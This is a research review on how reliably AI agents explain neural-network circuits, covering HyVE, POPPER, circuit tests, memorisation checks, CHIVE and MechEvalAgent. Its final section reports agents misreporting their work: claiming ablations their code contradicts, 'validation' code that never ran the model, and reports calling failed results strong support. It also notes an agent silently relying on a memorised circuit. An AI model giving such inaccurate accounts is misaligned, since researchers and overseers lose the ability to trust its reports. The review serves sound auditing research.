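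For the first MLP in the running-fraction model this hardly matters, since effects of 0.97 and 0.99 would clear any reasonable threshold. The Llama-3-8B addition circuit has harder cases. Khan and colleagues identified the head L15H3 as the main carrier of the third number. When they patched in its output from a prompt with a different third number, the model switched to that prompt's answer only 2% of the time, although its raw score (logit) for that answer rose by 0.73. An agent that counted changed answers might reject a true explanation that an agent measuring scores might support.

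Measuring scores can also be misleading. The same kind of patch on the layer 29 MLP raised the score by about 1.3, even though removing that MLP did no harm. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the choice of measure among several decisions that affect an intervention's outcome but that researchers often don't state.

HyVE's rule also gives conflicting verdicts on hypotheses that predict no effect. If the first MLP treats "a" and "c" alike, swapping its outputs between them should change nothing. If nothing changes, the rule calls for "support" because the result matches the prediction, but also for "refute" because there is no effect.

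A refutation can also mean that the agent got no usable evidence, for example because its code kept crashing. A third verdict would separate these cases from real refutations. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), a model lists the ways a planned action could fail before it checks any of them. It must then mark each one as confirmed, dismissed or unresolved. Because the list is fixed in advance, the model can't drop or reword an item after seeing the evidence.

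Khan and colleagues don't report how often HyVE supports false hypotheses or refutes true ones. The closest measurements come from finance. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave agents simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors, and asked whether their forecasts would beat the historical average. Some samples contained a weak real predictor and others none. Liu then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agents to claim success only if they would reject "no predictability" at the 5% significance level, taking into account every model they had tried.

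| Agent | False positives, no rule | False positives, 5% rule | Real predictors detected, no rule | Real predictors detected, 5% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 3% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 0% | 59% | 6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% | 1% | 71% | 15% |

The false-positive rates come from 110 samples and the detection rates from 80. A conventional regression test had an 8% false-positive rate and detected 56% of the real predictors. The rule nearly eliminated false positives, but Sol and Terra missed most of the real predictors when they used it. HyVE's preference for "refute" could similarly lead it to reject correct explanations.

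The verdicts also depended on what the agents were told beforehand. In a separate experiment, Opus claimed success in 32% of samples when told that such forecasts were very unlikely to work, and in 61% when told that earlier research had found a real signal. HyVE's system prompt contains a mild hint of the second kind, describing the components as already "identified as causally relevant to the task".

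### Revising a hypothesis after it fails

After a refutation, HyVE's backbone proposes another hypothesis, with instructions to address why the last one failed and to constrain the new one accordingly. This worked well for head L16H1 in the addition circuit.

HyVE first hypothesized that L16H1 was the main carrier of the third number, but ablating it caused no drop in accuracy. HyVE then proposed that other heads had compensated, and predicted that L16H1 would matter once L15H3 and L15H31 were also ablated. The triple ablation described earlier matched this prediction. The backbone could instead have kept its original hypothesis by asserting, without a test, that other heads had compensated. That might have been true, but the same could be said of any component whose removal has no effect, including those that do nothing.

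This revision is legitimate because the new prediction could have failed. The first experiment couldn't distinguish a backup head from an idle one, since ablating either alone has no effect. They differ only when the other two heads are also ablated. Zeroing an idle head would then change nothing, but in Khan and colleagues' measurements, zeroing L16H1 after the other two cut accuracy from 41.4% to 12.1%.

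The triple ablation still doesn't show that L16H1 carries the third number, because a damaged model might lose accuracy for other reasons. In a separate test of this, Khan and colleagues suppressed the other two heads and blocked only L16H1's attention to the third number. Accuracy fell to the same 12.1%.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* credits three of its most useful results to numerical thresholds that made failures hard to explain away.

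If all three hypotheses fail, HyVE keeps one as tentative, but that status could easily get lost later. The prompt that assigns roles has only one field for hypotheses, labelled "validated hypotheses", and the next prompt begins with the statement that all components have been validated. Neither published template has a place to mark an explanation as tentative. Khan and colleagues themselves recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers.

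### The cost of repeated attempts

Each new hypothesis is another chance for a false one to pass. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a false hypothesis has a 20% chance of passing and that the agent tries three. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

or about 49%. With a 5% chance per attempt, the total would be 14%. To keep the total at 5%, each attempt would need a false-positive rate of about 1.7%.

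HyVE's attempts are probably not independent. If the backbone writes three similar hypotheses and tests them in the same way, they will tend to pass or fail together, which brings the chance that at least one passes below 49%. But the backbone also receives the reason each hypothesis failed, so it may learn to write hypotheses that fit the results without being true, and these could pass more than 20% of the time.

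### How much a "supported" verdict is worth

A verdict is informative only if true explanations pass more often than false ones. Let π be the probability that an explanation is true before the test, t the chance that a true explanation passes, and f the chance that a false one passes. After a "supported" verdict, the probability that the explanation is true is

(π × t) / (π × t + (1 − π) × f)

The rates below are again illustrations, since nobody has measured them for HyVE.

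| Probability before the test | True explanations that pass | False explanations that pass | Probability after "supported" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 5% | 94% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 50% |

The third row shows how a weakened test might perform. Most false explanations pass it, so passing raises confidence by only 7 percentage points. At the rates Liu measured for Opus, a positive verdict would raise confidence from 50% to about 69% without the 5% rule and to about 94% with it. By this measure, the rule made a positive verdict much more informative, even though Opus found fewer of the real predictors with it.

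By the same formula, a "supported" verdict on the third attempt is as reliable as one on the first if each new hypothesis is as likely to be true as the last. The 49% figure applies to a component for which all three hypotheses are false. In practice, two failures may be a sign that the agent doesn't understand the component, which would lower π for the third attempt. The agent may also have learned something from them, as with L16H1, which would raise π. Khan and colleagues counted how many components passed on each attempt. Comparing the accuracy of the explanations that passed at each attempt would show which effect is stronger.

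One way to test whether an agent's positive verdicts mean anything is to run it on data with no signal. Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, did this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex on 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question. They collected 100 answers on the real data and 100 on data whose columns they had shuffled. The agent's answers consistently leaned towards "yes" and differed clearly from its answers on the shuffled data for only five datasets. For one of the other six, its average answer was on the "yes" side, but its answers overlapped too much with those on the shuffled data.

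### POPPER: many tests with one error rate

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, an agent system that can keep testing a hypothesis without accumulating false positives. The paper applies POPPER to claims in fields such as biology and economics. One claim is that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use as a signal.

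POPPER tries to falsify the null hypothesis, which here is that ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2. It repeats these steps:

1. One agent proposes something that should be true if the null hypothesis is true, such as that ZAP70's activity doesn't correlate with the activity of genes related to interleukin-2. The agent sees descriptions of the datasets but not the data, so it can't choose a test because the result looks good.
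2. A language model rates how strongly the null hypothesis implies this consequence. POPPER discards the test if the rating is too low.
3. Another agent writes and runs the analysis. It reports a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the consequence is true.
4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests.
5. If the product reaches 1/α, where α is the false-positive rate the user will accept, POPPER accepts the original hypothesis. Otherwise it continues until it has used up its tests.

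The conversion is

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The published example fits κ = ½, which gives e = 1 / (2√p).

An e-value averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection* (2026) explains that, by Markov's inequality, the probability that an e-value reaches 1/α is then at most α. The running product behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Someone who starts with $1 has at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching $10, however they decide when to stop. POPPER can therefore stop as soon as it has enough evidence.

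These are the results for ZAP70:

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions between proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlated gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.67 |
| Variants that affect ZAP70's activity | none | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| Rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

The third test produced no p-value, and Huang and colleagues list no e-value for it. Their final product fits the formula only if they counted the test as 0.5, the same as a completely negative result. With α at 10%, the threshold is 10, and the product met it, so the hypothesis passed.

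To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled the data so that every null hypothesis was true. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet and α at 10%, POPPER wrongly accepted 10.3% of hypotheses on a benchmark drawn from published research, and 8.2% and 8.5% on two gene benchmarks. It accepted 58% to 64% of the true hypotheses. When the researchers instead combined the p-values with a standard older method, the false positive rate rose to 17% to 31%.

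The guarantee depends on the agents doing their steps correctly. When Claude 3.5 Haiku replaced Sonnet, false positives on one gene benchmark reached 78%, even though the formula was the same. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) found that current agents don't reason reliably about statistics when testing hypotheses, though training on tasks with verified answers helped substantially.

POPPER also controls the error rate for only one hypothesis at a time. If an agent tested three false hypotheses at 10% each, as HyVE might for a single component, the chance of accepting at least one could reach 27%. Raising the threshold for each from 10 to 30 would bring that chance back to at most 10%. For a benchmark of many components, a researcher might prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted explanations that are false. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False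 Discovery Rate Control* (2026) does this for findings about model behaviour.

To use POPPER on a neural network, an agent would need p-values from its interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes comparing an explanation's score with scores from randomised networks:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random networks)

The same calculation could use other heads in the same network. To test L16H1, an agent could suppress L15H3 and L15H31, then zero each of 99 randomly chosen heads in turn. If none of them lowered accuracy as much as L16H1 did, p would be 1/100 and the e-value would be 5. That is good evidence that L16H1 is unusual, but POPPER would still require another test before accepting the hypothesis at α = 10%.

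### Statistical tests for circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Claudia Shi and colleagues developed tests for a different kind of claim, that a particular circuit is responsible for a behaviour. Three of the tests are strict:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit by itself should outperform the full model about as often as the full model outperforms it, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points either way.
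- **Independence:** after removing the circuit, the performance of what remains should have no statistical relationship to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** the circuit should have no unnecessary connections. The test compares the effect of removing each connection with the effect of removing a random connection added to the circuit, and lowers the significance level to account for the number of connections tested.

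They applied these tests to six published circuits. Two came from compiled transformers, including one that computes the proportion of "x" tokens.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, small transformer | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, small transformer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John sentences, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
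| Choosing a later year, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits that failed were still much better than chance. In a more flexible test, Shi and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random ones. To pass, a circuit had to match the full model better than at least 96 of them, which is enough to conclude, at the 5% significance level, that it would outperform more than 90% of random circuits. Both GPT-2 circuits matched the model significantly better than random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's connections.

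A circuit passes either of the strict tests, equivalence or independence, if the test finds no significant evidence against it, so an agent could make passing easier by running fewer prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these two tests miss a real difference. An agent that used them would need a minimum sample size, set before it saw any results.

The choice of ablation also affected the results. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from similar prompts, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This odd result did not occur with zero ablation.

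### Tests that do not follow from the claim

Neither POPPER's error control nor the circuit tests can help if the experiment doesn't test the explanation. Suppose an agent is testing the claim that the head in the running-fraction model gives every position equal weight, against the null hypothesis that it doesn't. If the agent mean-ablates the head and gets a p-value of 0.0001 against "ablation has no effect", the e-value is 50, and POPPER's rule would accept the claim after one test.

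But a head that gives each "x" triple weight would produce the same result, because ablating it also changes the output. A small p-value against "ablation has no effect" is no evidence against "the weights are unequal", because unequal weights don't imply that ablation has no effect. More prompts would only make the p-value smaller and increase confidence in the mistaken verdict. The circuit tests have the same limitation, because they check which components and connections matter but don't use the explanation of what each one computes.

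POPPER has two safeguards against this mistake. The agent that proposes a test also reviews the test's logical relevance to the hypothesis, and a language model then rates the relevance separately. When Huang and colleagues removed the separate rating, false positives on the gene benchmarks rose to 34% and 30%. Even with both safeguards, 17.2% of the failures they analysed came from tests that didn't follow from the null hypothesis. The rating model was also more lenient than the human raters, rating 85% of 90 sampled tests as strongly implied by the hypothesis, compared with 77% for the humans.

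## How accurate the final explanations are, and what the experiments add

A "supported" verdict means that an explanation passed a test that the agent itself designed. Checking whether the explanation is true requires a network whose workings researchers already know. Even when an explanation is correct, the experiments may have contributed nothing, because the backbone model could have guessed it from the examples or remembered it from a published paper.

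### Where the known answers come from

Khan and colleagues wrote the reference descriptions for AgenticInterpBench by hand, after tracing each trained component back to a line of the program its model learned to follow. The models come from InterpBench, which maps each component of a model's Tracr-compiled version to its trained counterpart. In the running-fraction model, for example, the averaging head is head 0 of its layer in the compiled version and head 2 in the trained one.

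The benchmark covers 84 models and 163 components. The circuits are small, with an average of 1.94 components and a maximum of ten, and they perform tasks such as counting, sorting and matching. Khan and colleagues excluded two InterpBench models of the Mary and John task because a backbone model might have memorized the published account of that circuit.

Each component also has one of five role tags:

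| Tag | What the component does | Type | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | Transforms the input at each position separately into something other than a yes or no | MLP | 72 |
| Combiner | Merges two or more signals into one | MLP | 33 |
| Indicator | Detects a property and gives a yes-or-no signal | MLP | 15 |
| Aggregator | Summarises several positions, for example as a count | Attention head | 32 |
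| Router | Copies content from one position to another | Attention head | 11 |

Tags can easily be scored automatically, but they are easy to guess. An agent that tagged every MLP as a mapper and every attention head as an aggregator would be right about 104 of the 163 components (64%) without running any code.

### Accuracy of the four backbones

These are HyVE's results on the full benchmark, from June 2026:

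| Backbone | Role tags | Component descriptions | Task descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The tag and task columns give the share of correct answers. A component description earns 1 if it is correct, 0.5 if partly correct and 0 if wrong. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both judged the descriptions, and the lower score counted.

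The tag scores are modest compared with the 64% that guessing would achieve. Qwen's score of 0.67 means it tagged about five more components correctly than guessing would. Its descriptions of the same components averaged only 0.25, so a correct tag is weak evidence that an agent knows what a component does. In one description, an agent wrote that a head "mainly routes residual content" and preserves local information at the letter "c", but the head counts how many times each token has appeared so far.

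The description scores are fairly strict. With Gemini as the only judge, Claude's descriptions would have scored 0.68. The scores also agree well with human ratings (kappa of 0.76 for component descriptions and 0.80 for task descriptions), so they are a more reliable basis for comparison than the ratings of validation plans.

Khan and colleagues repeated the runs three times on 31 of the tasks. Gemini again described the most tasks correctly (0.86), followed by Claude (0.72), GPT-5.4 (0.58) and Qwen (0.29). However, Qwen's tag accuracy on these tasks was 0.75, just below Gemini's 0.76, which is another reason not to rely much on the tags.

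### HyVE without its experiments

Khan and colleagues also ran HyVE with one stage removed. Without validation, the backbone's first hypothesis goes into the final account untested. Without observation, the backbone states a hypothesis before it has any data on the component, but still tests it by intervention.

| Backbone | Version of HyVE | Component descriptions | Task descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
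| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| | No validation | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| | No observation | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| | No validation | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| | No observation | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| | No validation | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| | No observation | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | Full | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| | No validation | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| | No observation | 0.21 | 0.23 |

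Validation raised the component description scores by at most 0.07. Claude's first hypotheses scored 0.51 before any intervention, nearly 90% of its final score. Validation improved task descriptions more for Gemini and Claude, which got about 12 and 8 more of the 84 tasks right, but GPT-5.4 gained only two or three tasks and Qwen one.

GPT-5.4 and Qwen gained least from validation, and their code crashed most often. The crashes may explain the small gains, since a crashed experiment can't correct a hypothesis, but four backbones are too few to establish the link. Qwen's share of successful calls rose from 0.62 to 0.85 when HyVE skipped validation, which suggests that its crashes were concentrated in the intervention code.

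Some of the gains may come from extra attempts and computing time rather than from the interventions, because validation also allows the backbone up to three hypotheses per component instead of one. Some of Gemini's 12 extra tasks, for example, could come from having a second try. Khan and colleagues could separate these effects by comparing the full version with one that keeps the loop of three hypotheses but allows only further observation.

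Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a test helps researchers decide which of the agent's explanations to trust. They need that help when they study an unfamiliar circuit, because they have no known answer to check against. Validation could provide it without ever changing an explanation, if the supported explanations were right more often than the tentative ones. Khan and colleagues take a similar view. They treat the version without validation purely as a diagnostic, and hold that even a correct explanation needs a causal test before anyone accepts it.

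### Task descriptions from the examples alone

The task scores are the weakest evidence about the experiments, because HyVE's backbone also has examples of the task. Under the final prompt, the backbone must infer the task from both the examples and the mechanisms, "prioritize the examples" if they conflict, and then check its description against at least two examples. It could therefore misunderstand every component and still describe the task correctly. Claude Code, which often ran no intervention, matched HyVE's task accuracy on the 31 tasks they shared.

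The component findings have some influence, since every backbone described fewer tasks correctly when HyVE ran without one of its stages. The drop could mean that good findings help the backbone understand the task, or that bad hypotheses mislead it about a task it could have worked out from the examples. Claude's score fell to 0.57 without the observation stage, and it might have done better with no component hypotheses. Testing this would require a baseline run with only the examples, which the experiments lack.

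### The addition circuit in Llama-3-8B

The Llama-3-8B circuit is a harder test because it comes from a naturally trained model. The prompts have the form "A+B+C=", with each number between 0 and 100. Khan and colleagues worked out the roles of the circuit's ten components by intervening on 99 prompts that the model answered correctly.

The evidence for head L16H21, which carries the first number to the final position, is typical of the clearer cases. The head attended most strongly to the first number in all 99 prompts. Zeroing its output at the final position cut accuracy from 100% to 19.2%. Blocking only its attention to the first number cut accuracy to 10.1%, while blocking its attention to either of the other numbers had no effect. When Khan and colleagues patched in the head's output from a prompt with a different first number, the model switched to that prompt's answer 98% of the time.

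Four more heads carry the second and third numbers, and one MLP helps with the arithmetic. The remaining two MLPs and two heads are decoys, which look important under the logit lens but have little effect on the model's output.

Three people rated each description, and the majority decided:

| Backbone | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
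| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had scored highest on the benchmark's task descriptions and had matched Claude on its components, so those scores predicted performance on this circuit poorly. One likely reason is that the benchmark contains no decoys. All of its 163 components do something in their circuit, so mistaking a suggestive pattern for a cause rarely lowers a backbone's score.

This case is also the best evidence that the experiments can matter. HyVE's standard prompt describes the listed components as causally relevant, which is misleading for the four decoys, and the logit lens is misleading in the same way. Claude and GPT-5.4 still generally distinguished the redundant late components from the necessary ones. They could hardly have learned this from the examples, and they are unlikely to have remembered it, because the paper that described the circuit came out after their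 reported training cut-offs. Interventions are the most plausible explanation, as they were when HyVE revised its account of L16H1. However, this is one circuit, and Claude's lead over GPT-5.4 comes from two components.

### Comparison with six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues used expert explanations as the reference. Their agent analysed six circuits that other researchers had already explained and sorted into groups of components with the same function:

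| Task | Target model | Components | Published groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient (Mary and John) | GPT-2 small | 18 heads | 6 |
| Name the recipient (Mary and John) | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Complete "from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year | GPT-2 small | 8 heads, 4 MLPs | 2 |
| Give the last letter of an acronym | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Name the colour of an object | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
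| Name the object in a given box | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

GPT-5 judged the agent's explanations by matching each one to a published group description. Haklay and colleagues also scored the agent's descriptions of whole groups and checked whether the agent had grouped the components as the experts did. They analysed each circuit three times and grouped each set of results five times.

The agent's explanations were reasonably accurate but usually not a perfect match. Overall, the agent did no better than the one-shot version, so designing its own experiments gave it no consistent advantage.

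The scoring could have hidden an advantage. The judge chose from only two to seven descriptions, so a vague explanation and a precise one could earn the same point. In the later-year task, one published group contains all the MLPs and the other all the heads, so the type of component is enough to tell them apart. Haklay and colleagues add that comparing final answers gives their agent no credit for testing its ideas on new prompts and revising them.

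Agreement with a published explanation also measures accuracy only to the extent that the published explanation is itself accurate. The original account of the Pythia-160M circuit calls head 2.6 a "previous token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently find this pattern. Haklay and colleagues then ran the head on 150 texts from the Pile, a large text collection, and the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

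An agent that described this head accurately could be marked wrong. However, the 42% isn't enough to reject the original label, because the label described the head's role in Mary and John sentences, and a head may behave more regularly on those than on general text.

A published group of 40 attention heads in LLaMA-7B has a similar problem. The heads supposedly fetch the object from the box in the question, but that description doesn't fit them all equally well. Across 500 prompts, one head attended most strongly to the correct object 90% of the time and another only 2% of the time.

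### Answers from memory

Haklay and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.1 to describe the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small from memory, without experiments or web access. The response they print gives the correct layer, number and role for 16 of the circuit's 18 heads. It omits the other two, which push against the correct answer, and wrongly adds two heads to one of the groups. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit.

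This was not apparent from the agent's reports. Claude did not mention that it recognised the task, mostly used its own terms for the heads, and made mistakes about a circuit it could describe from memory. On the box task, Claude said it didn't know the published circuit, but it could still guess a similar mechanism. Researchers have studied few circuits in this much detail, so an informed guess can be close to correct.

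To find out how far the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues gradually corrupted its experimental results on the Mary and John task:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The agent receives the real results when α is 0 and only shuffled ones when α is 1. Suppose a head gives 0.87 of its attention to the correct name. Ignoring the smaller weights, when α is 0.7 the results show about 0.26 on the name and about 0.61 on a random token. The random token has the higher weight in any one prompt, but if it changes from prompt to prompt, the agent can still find the name by comparing several prompts. When α is 0.9, the weight on the name is only 0.09.

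Accuracy changed little up to a noise level (α) of 0.7, but above that both the agent and the one-shot version got much worse. Pure recall would be equally accurate at any noise level, so the experimental results must have affected the answers. Memory could still have helped, because a backbone that has memorized the circuit's six roles needs only enough evidence to choose among them, which is much easier than discovering a role. Haklay and colleagues acknowledge that the stable accuracy at lower noise levels could come from memory or from recovering the real pattern through the noise.

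The noise test also can't show that the agent's own choice of experiments was useful, because the one-shot version depended on its standard batch of results in the same way.

AgenticInterpBench reduces the memory problem because its 84 circuits are far less well known, but it may not eliminate it. InterpBench has been public since 2024, so the programs could have been in a backbone's training data.

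### Grouping components by swapping them

Haklay and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no expert reference. If two attention heads perform the same function, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output.

A head has weights that determine where it attends and separate weights that determine what it writes to the residual stream. Haklay and colleagues swap each kind separately between two heads. They measure the change in the model's next-token probabilities as a Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if the probabilities stay the same. The distance between the heads is the average over the two swaps:

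distance = ½ × (change from swapping where they attend + change from swapping what they write)

They calculated this for every pair of heads in a circuit, using 40 prompts. They then gave each grouping a silhouette score, which compares a head's average distance from its own group (a) with its average distance from the nearest other group (b):

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A head at an average distance of 0.1 from its own group and 0.4 from the nearest other group would score 0.75. A negative score means that the head is closer to another group than to its own. These are the average scores for each grouping:

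| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box contents | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems beat random grouping on every task, but the agent outscored the one-shot version on only two of the five. Most of the differences between the two systems were smaller than the variation from run to run. On four tasks, groupings that scored better also tended to agree more with the published ones, but there was almost no such relationship for Pythia-160M.

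The measure has serious limits, and Haklay and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. It scores only the grouping, not the explanation, so a group of heads that copy names would get the same score even if the agent called them date detectors. It covers attention heads but not MLPs. Memory can still inflate the score, because a backbone that recited the published groups would score the same as those groups.

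Swapping heads can also give misleading results. Two unrelated heads may look alike if backup heads compensate for the swap. Two heads that do the same job in distant layers may look different, because the residual stream holds different information at each layer. Even the published groups scored only 0.02 on the colour task, which could reflect a problem with either the groups or the measure.

### Explanations of behaviour

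Other researchers test whether an explanation predicts what a model will do next, which doesn't require an answer key. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) introduced CHIVE, an agent system that explains a model's behaviour by editing its prompts.

One investigation began with an error by the language model Gemma-3-27B. A script contained a function called `randomNum(max, min)`, and in 26 of 30 responses Gemma wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns values from 2 to 11. After the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. The explanation was that the names "max" and "min" had caused the error.

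CHIVE's agent runs 5 to 15 such edits per behaviour, for roughly $1 to $2 in total. Many of the written explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so Karvonen and colleagues take their correct answers from the measured results instead. They turn each selected edit into a claim that it changes the behaviour. The claim counts as true if the edit shifted the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it shifted the rate by at most 15.

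They then tested whether interpretability tools help another agent judge these claims. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, received the conversation and the claim, and could make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the target model's activations. The tools were a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to answer questions about activations, and a model trained to describe activations in words.

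None of the tools improved on reading the conversation alone. This held for two target models, and also when the agent was GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests where an agent had to find an unusual habit that researchers had trained a model to hide.

The tools often picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The output of the tool that describes activations in words explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the true claims. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such readings are only suggestive and should ideally be checked by changing the prompt or the activations.

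This result is consistent with the broader argument against relying on observation, but it does not measure what interventions add. Karvonen and colleagues excluded activation patching and steering because an agent with these tools could come close to running the experiment whose result it is supposed to predict.

CHIVE's explanations also make a different kind of claim from HyVE's. Editing a prompt can show which part of the input matters, but not which component of the model uses it. In the running-fraction model, changing an "a" to an "x" would raise the fraction whether the first MLP marks the letter or computes the whole answer.

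### Models that predict patching results

Karvonen and colleagues also used their data to train models to predict how edits would change the models' own behaviour. The models improved on types of prompts that were not in the training data. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* reused CHIVE for a similar purpose, with Qwen3.6-27B as the target model.

The 2026 paper used two sets of 2,000 user prompts. Its data included 1,753 edits that changed the rate of a behaviour by at least 50 percentage points or by at most 10.

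In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first posted in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to predict the results of activation patching. In their example, the target model reads "Paris is the capital of", and the patched activation comes from a run on "Rome is the capital of". A second model, the explainer, receives the prompt, the position and the patched activation, and must predict whether the target model's answer will change and what the answer will be.

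With Qwen3-8B as the target model, they compared three explainers:

| Explainer | Whole prediction correct | Score for predicting whether the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 80.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 24.4 |

The last column is an F1 score, averaged over the changed and unchanged cases. Li and colleagues balanced their data so that half of the patches changed the answer. If the test data had the same balance, an explainer that knew the original answer and always predicted "no change" could get up to 50% of whole predictions right. But its F1 score would be only about 33, so the trained explainers had learned to do much more than predict "no change".

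Qwen predicted its own results better than Llama did, which Li and colleagues interpret as a sign that a model has privileged access to its own workings. Qwen still got more than a third of the whole predictions wrong.

These explainers predict the result of one patch and don't describe what a component computes. The patches are also coarser than HyVE's. Each replaces the residual stream at one position across a quarter of the model's layers, so a correct prediction doesn't identify a particular head or MLP. An agent could use such predictions to choose which patches to run first, but it would still have to run them. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes settings, researchers must always validate a model's account of itself with more rigorous methods.

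## Checking the agent's report against the experiment it ran

An agent's report can describe an ablation that its code never performed. A reader can't detect this from the report alone, because an invented experiment reads the same as a real one. Researchers at the University of Chicago have documented several mismatches between reports and code and built an agent called MechEvalAgent to look for them.

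### Mismatches between reports and code

*MechEvalAgent* (Bai, Holtzman and Tan, 2025) describes agents that used terms such as "ablation" and "patching" without following the procedures behind them. Some claimed ablation studies that their code contradicted, and others claimed causal validation but ran only non-causal checks. The study covers only three projects, one of them written by humans, so it doesn't establish how common the problem is.

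In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan describes an agent working on a task like the one with Mary and John. The agent's "validation" code checked only whether each component of its proposed circuit was in a list of source nodes, the components the agent could choose from. The code never ran the target model, so any circuit made of listed components would pass, even one picked at random. A real validation could run the model with only the proposed circuit intact and check whether the model still names the right person.

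An agent can also run a proper experiment and then misreport the result. *The Story is Not the Science*, the group's February 2026 paper, describes another agent that studied the Mary and John circuit. This agent measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name the circuit kept by itself:

retention = 100 × (logit difference with the circuit alone) / (logit difference with the full model)

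The logit difference is the raw score for the correct name minus the score for the other name. The result was −4.2%, so the circuit alone slightly favoured the wrong name, yet the agent concluded in its report that the circuit "strongly supports" the hypothesis. The Chicago researchers suspect the agent may have relied on its memory of published work.

In another project, about questions that a model can't answer from the context, ablating the circuit the agent proposed had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. The agent still claimed in its report that the circuit was important.

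### How MechEvalAgent audits a project

MechEvalAgent runs on Claude Code and uses Goodfire's Scribe to execute notebooks. Separate agents handle different parts of the audit:

1. **Collect the files.** These are the plan, the code and data, a walkthrough of the code, and the report. For projects by agents, MechEvalAgent also receives the human's original prompt. Published human projects rarely include a plan, so the researchers take the goals and methods from the paper.
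2. **Compare the plan, code and claims.** One agent checks whether the code carries out the plan and whether the recorded results support the conclusions. Another compares the plan with the human's prompt.
3. **Rerun the experiment.** An agent tests whether the code runs and computes what it is supposed to. Another repeats the experiment in a new session without seeing the report, so it can't copy the original numbers. A further agent then compares the two sets of results, which should agree to within 5%.
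4. **Test whether the findings generalize.** The agent has up to three attempts to find another model or new data where the finding holds. One successful example is enough.
5. **Fill in a checklist.** It has 23 pass-or-fail items, with 9 on coherence, 11 on reproducibility and 3 on generalizability. Each verdict comes with a short reason.

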